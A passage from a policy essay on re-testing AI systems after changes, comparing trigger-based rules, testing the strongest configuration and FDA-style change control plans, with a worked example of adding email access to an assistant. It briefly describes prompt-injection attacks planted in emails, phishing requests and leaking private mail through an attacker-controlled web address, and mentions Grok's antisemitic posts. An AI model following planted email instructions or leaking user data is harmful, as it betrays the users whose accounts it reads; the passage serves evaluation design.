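The developer first writes down the range, for example a browser, a code runner, a mailbox, a budget of 50 million tokens per task and ten attempts. It tests several strong combinations and records the best score, B. If T is the score at which the risk becomes unacceptable and m is a safety margin for anything the testers missed, the result covers the range when

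B + m < T.

Suppose the best score on a set of cyberattack tasks is 9%, the margin is five points and the limit is 20%. The developer can later add the browser, or raise the budget from five million tokens to 50 million, without repeating these tests. A budget of 100 million tokens is outside the range and requires new tests.

The hard part is finding the strongest configuration. The gap between Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores shows how far a tester can underestimate a model by missing it. The result also needs an expiry date, because better scaffolds keep appearing.

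Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.7 already uses part of this approach. Abraham and Bucknall note that it reports some dangerous-capability results as the highest across several internal versions of the model, including some without safeguards. They count this as a weakness because the highest result doesn't describe the version customers use, but it is useful for setting an upper limit on capability.

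Testing the strongest configuration works poorly for behaviour because no configuration is "strongest" for honesty or restraint. The instructions that xAI blamed for Grok's antisemitic posts gave the model no new skill, so testing Grok with every available tool would not have predicted their effect.

A change inside the tested range can still call for new tests of behaviour and safeguards. Testers switch safeguards off to measure capability, so the results do not measure how often a classifier misses a dangerous request. A safeguard may also be weakest in a less capable configuration. For example, OpenAI's biology monitor did not cover gpt-5-main.

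### Approving a kind of change together with its test

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, can approve changes to an AI-based device before the manufacturer makes them. The manufacturer submits a predetermined change control plan with its application to sell the device. It can then make the changes in the plan without a new marketing application for each one (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*).

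An FDA presentation divides the plan into three parts. The description of modifications states what the manufacturer intends to change. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will make those changes. According to the guidance text reposted by Innolitics, this includes the methods for developing, validating and releasing each change so that the device stays safe and effective for all its intended patients. The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of the changes.

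Suppose a manufacturer sells software that marks possible bleeding on brain scans. Its plan might allow it to retrain the software each year and add two new makes of scanner. The protocol could require a test on 1,000 scans the developers have never used, with at least 95% of bleeds detected on every make of scanner. The impact assessment might cover the risk that more sensitive software raises more false alarms and slows down radiologists. If a new version detects 97% of bleeds overall but only 91% on one make, the manufacturer can't release it under the plan. Extending the software to tumours would fall outside the plan and probably require a new application.

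Such a plan sets the pass mark before anyone has promised customers a release date. It also has to describe possible changes specifically enough for someone to write a test protocol, such as "we may connect calendars with read-only access" rather than "we may add tools."

The method suits the scanning software because the device has one job and experts can establish the right answers. An assistant has so many uses that a protocol can list only some of the ways it might fail. A plan for intended changes also doesn't catch accidental ones unless its protocol requires checks on every release. The EU's AI Office doesn't approve changes in advance, so an AI developer there would have to approve its own plan, although an outside auditor could later check whether the developer had followed it.

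### Adding email access under each approach

Suppose an assistant can already chat, browse the web and run code, and its developer wants to let it read and send email from users' accounts. Attackers can reach the model more easily through email than through a browser, because anyone who knows the user's address can send it text without waiting for it to visit a page. The mailbox also contains private data, which the model could email out.

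A suitable test uses simulated mailboxes. Testers plant hostile instructions in incoming messages, ask the assistant to write and send phishing emails, and check whether it asks for confirmation before it sends or deletes anything. If 1,000 independent attacks all fail, the developer can be 95% confident that the true success rate of those kinds of attack is below about 0.3%.

The staffing figures below are invented to illustrate what work each approach requires. One person can run the standard benchmarks and safety prompts in two working days. Four people take ten days to build the mailbox tests, and two people take three days to run them. A full re-evaluation takes ten people 20 days, the period that the EU Code suggests for most evaluations.

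| Approach | Tests before launch | Earlier work | Work at launch | Delay at launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Triggers, no threshold crossed | Benchmarks and fixed safety prompts | Building those tests | 2 person-days | 2 days |
| Triggers, capability threshold crossed | The same, then a full re-evaluation | Building those tests | 202 person-days | 22 days |
| Strongest configuration, already tested with email | Mailbox tests of behaviour and safeguards | Capability tests with email | 46 person-days | 13 days |
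| Change control plan that covers email | Mailbox tests set out in the plan | 40 person-days, plus approval of the plan | 6 person-days | 3 days |

Under the three triggers, the new tool counts as a changed component, so the developer has to log and disclose it. The benchmarks and safety prompts may show no shift because they were written for an assistant without email access. The developer could then launch after two days without testing how the assistant handles hostile emails. If the developer treats email access as a new dangerous capability, it has to do a full re-evaluation, much of which may have little to do with email.

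Under the approach of testing the strongest configuration, the developer needs no new capability tests if the original assessment included email. A strict reading of the approach would then let the developer launch at once, but the product still needs mailbox tests, which account for the 13 days in the table. If the original assessment left email out, the developer has to run capability tests in addition to the mailbox tests.

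With a change control plan, the developer does the same 46 person-days of work on the mailbox tests, but does 40 of them before it has a launch date. The developer saves effort only if it can reuse the tests, for example when it later connects calendars or changes the underlying model. If nobody foresaw email access when writing the plan, the developer has to extend the plan and get the extension approved before using it, which could take longer than testing the change directly.

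Under any of the approaches, the mailbox tests have to include the tools the assistant already has, because testing the mailbox alone would miss leaks that involve both. For example, an assistant that can read email but not send it can still leak a private message through an unrestricted browser by putting the text into the address of a web page that an attacker controls.
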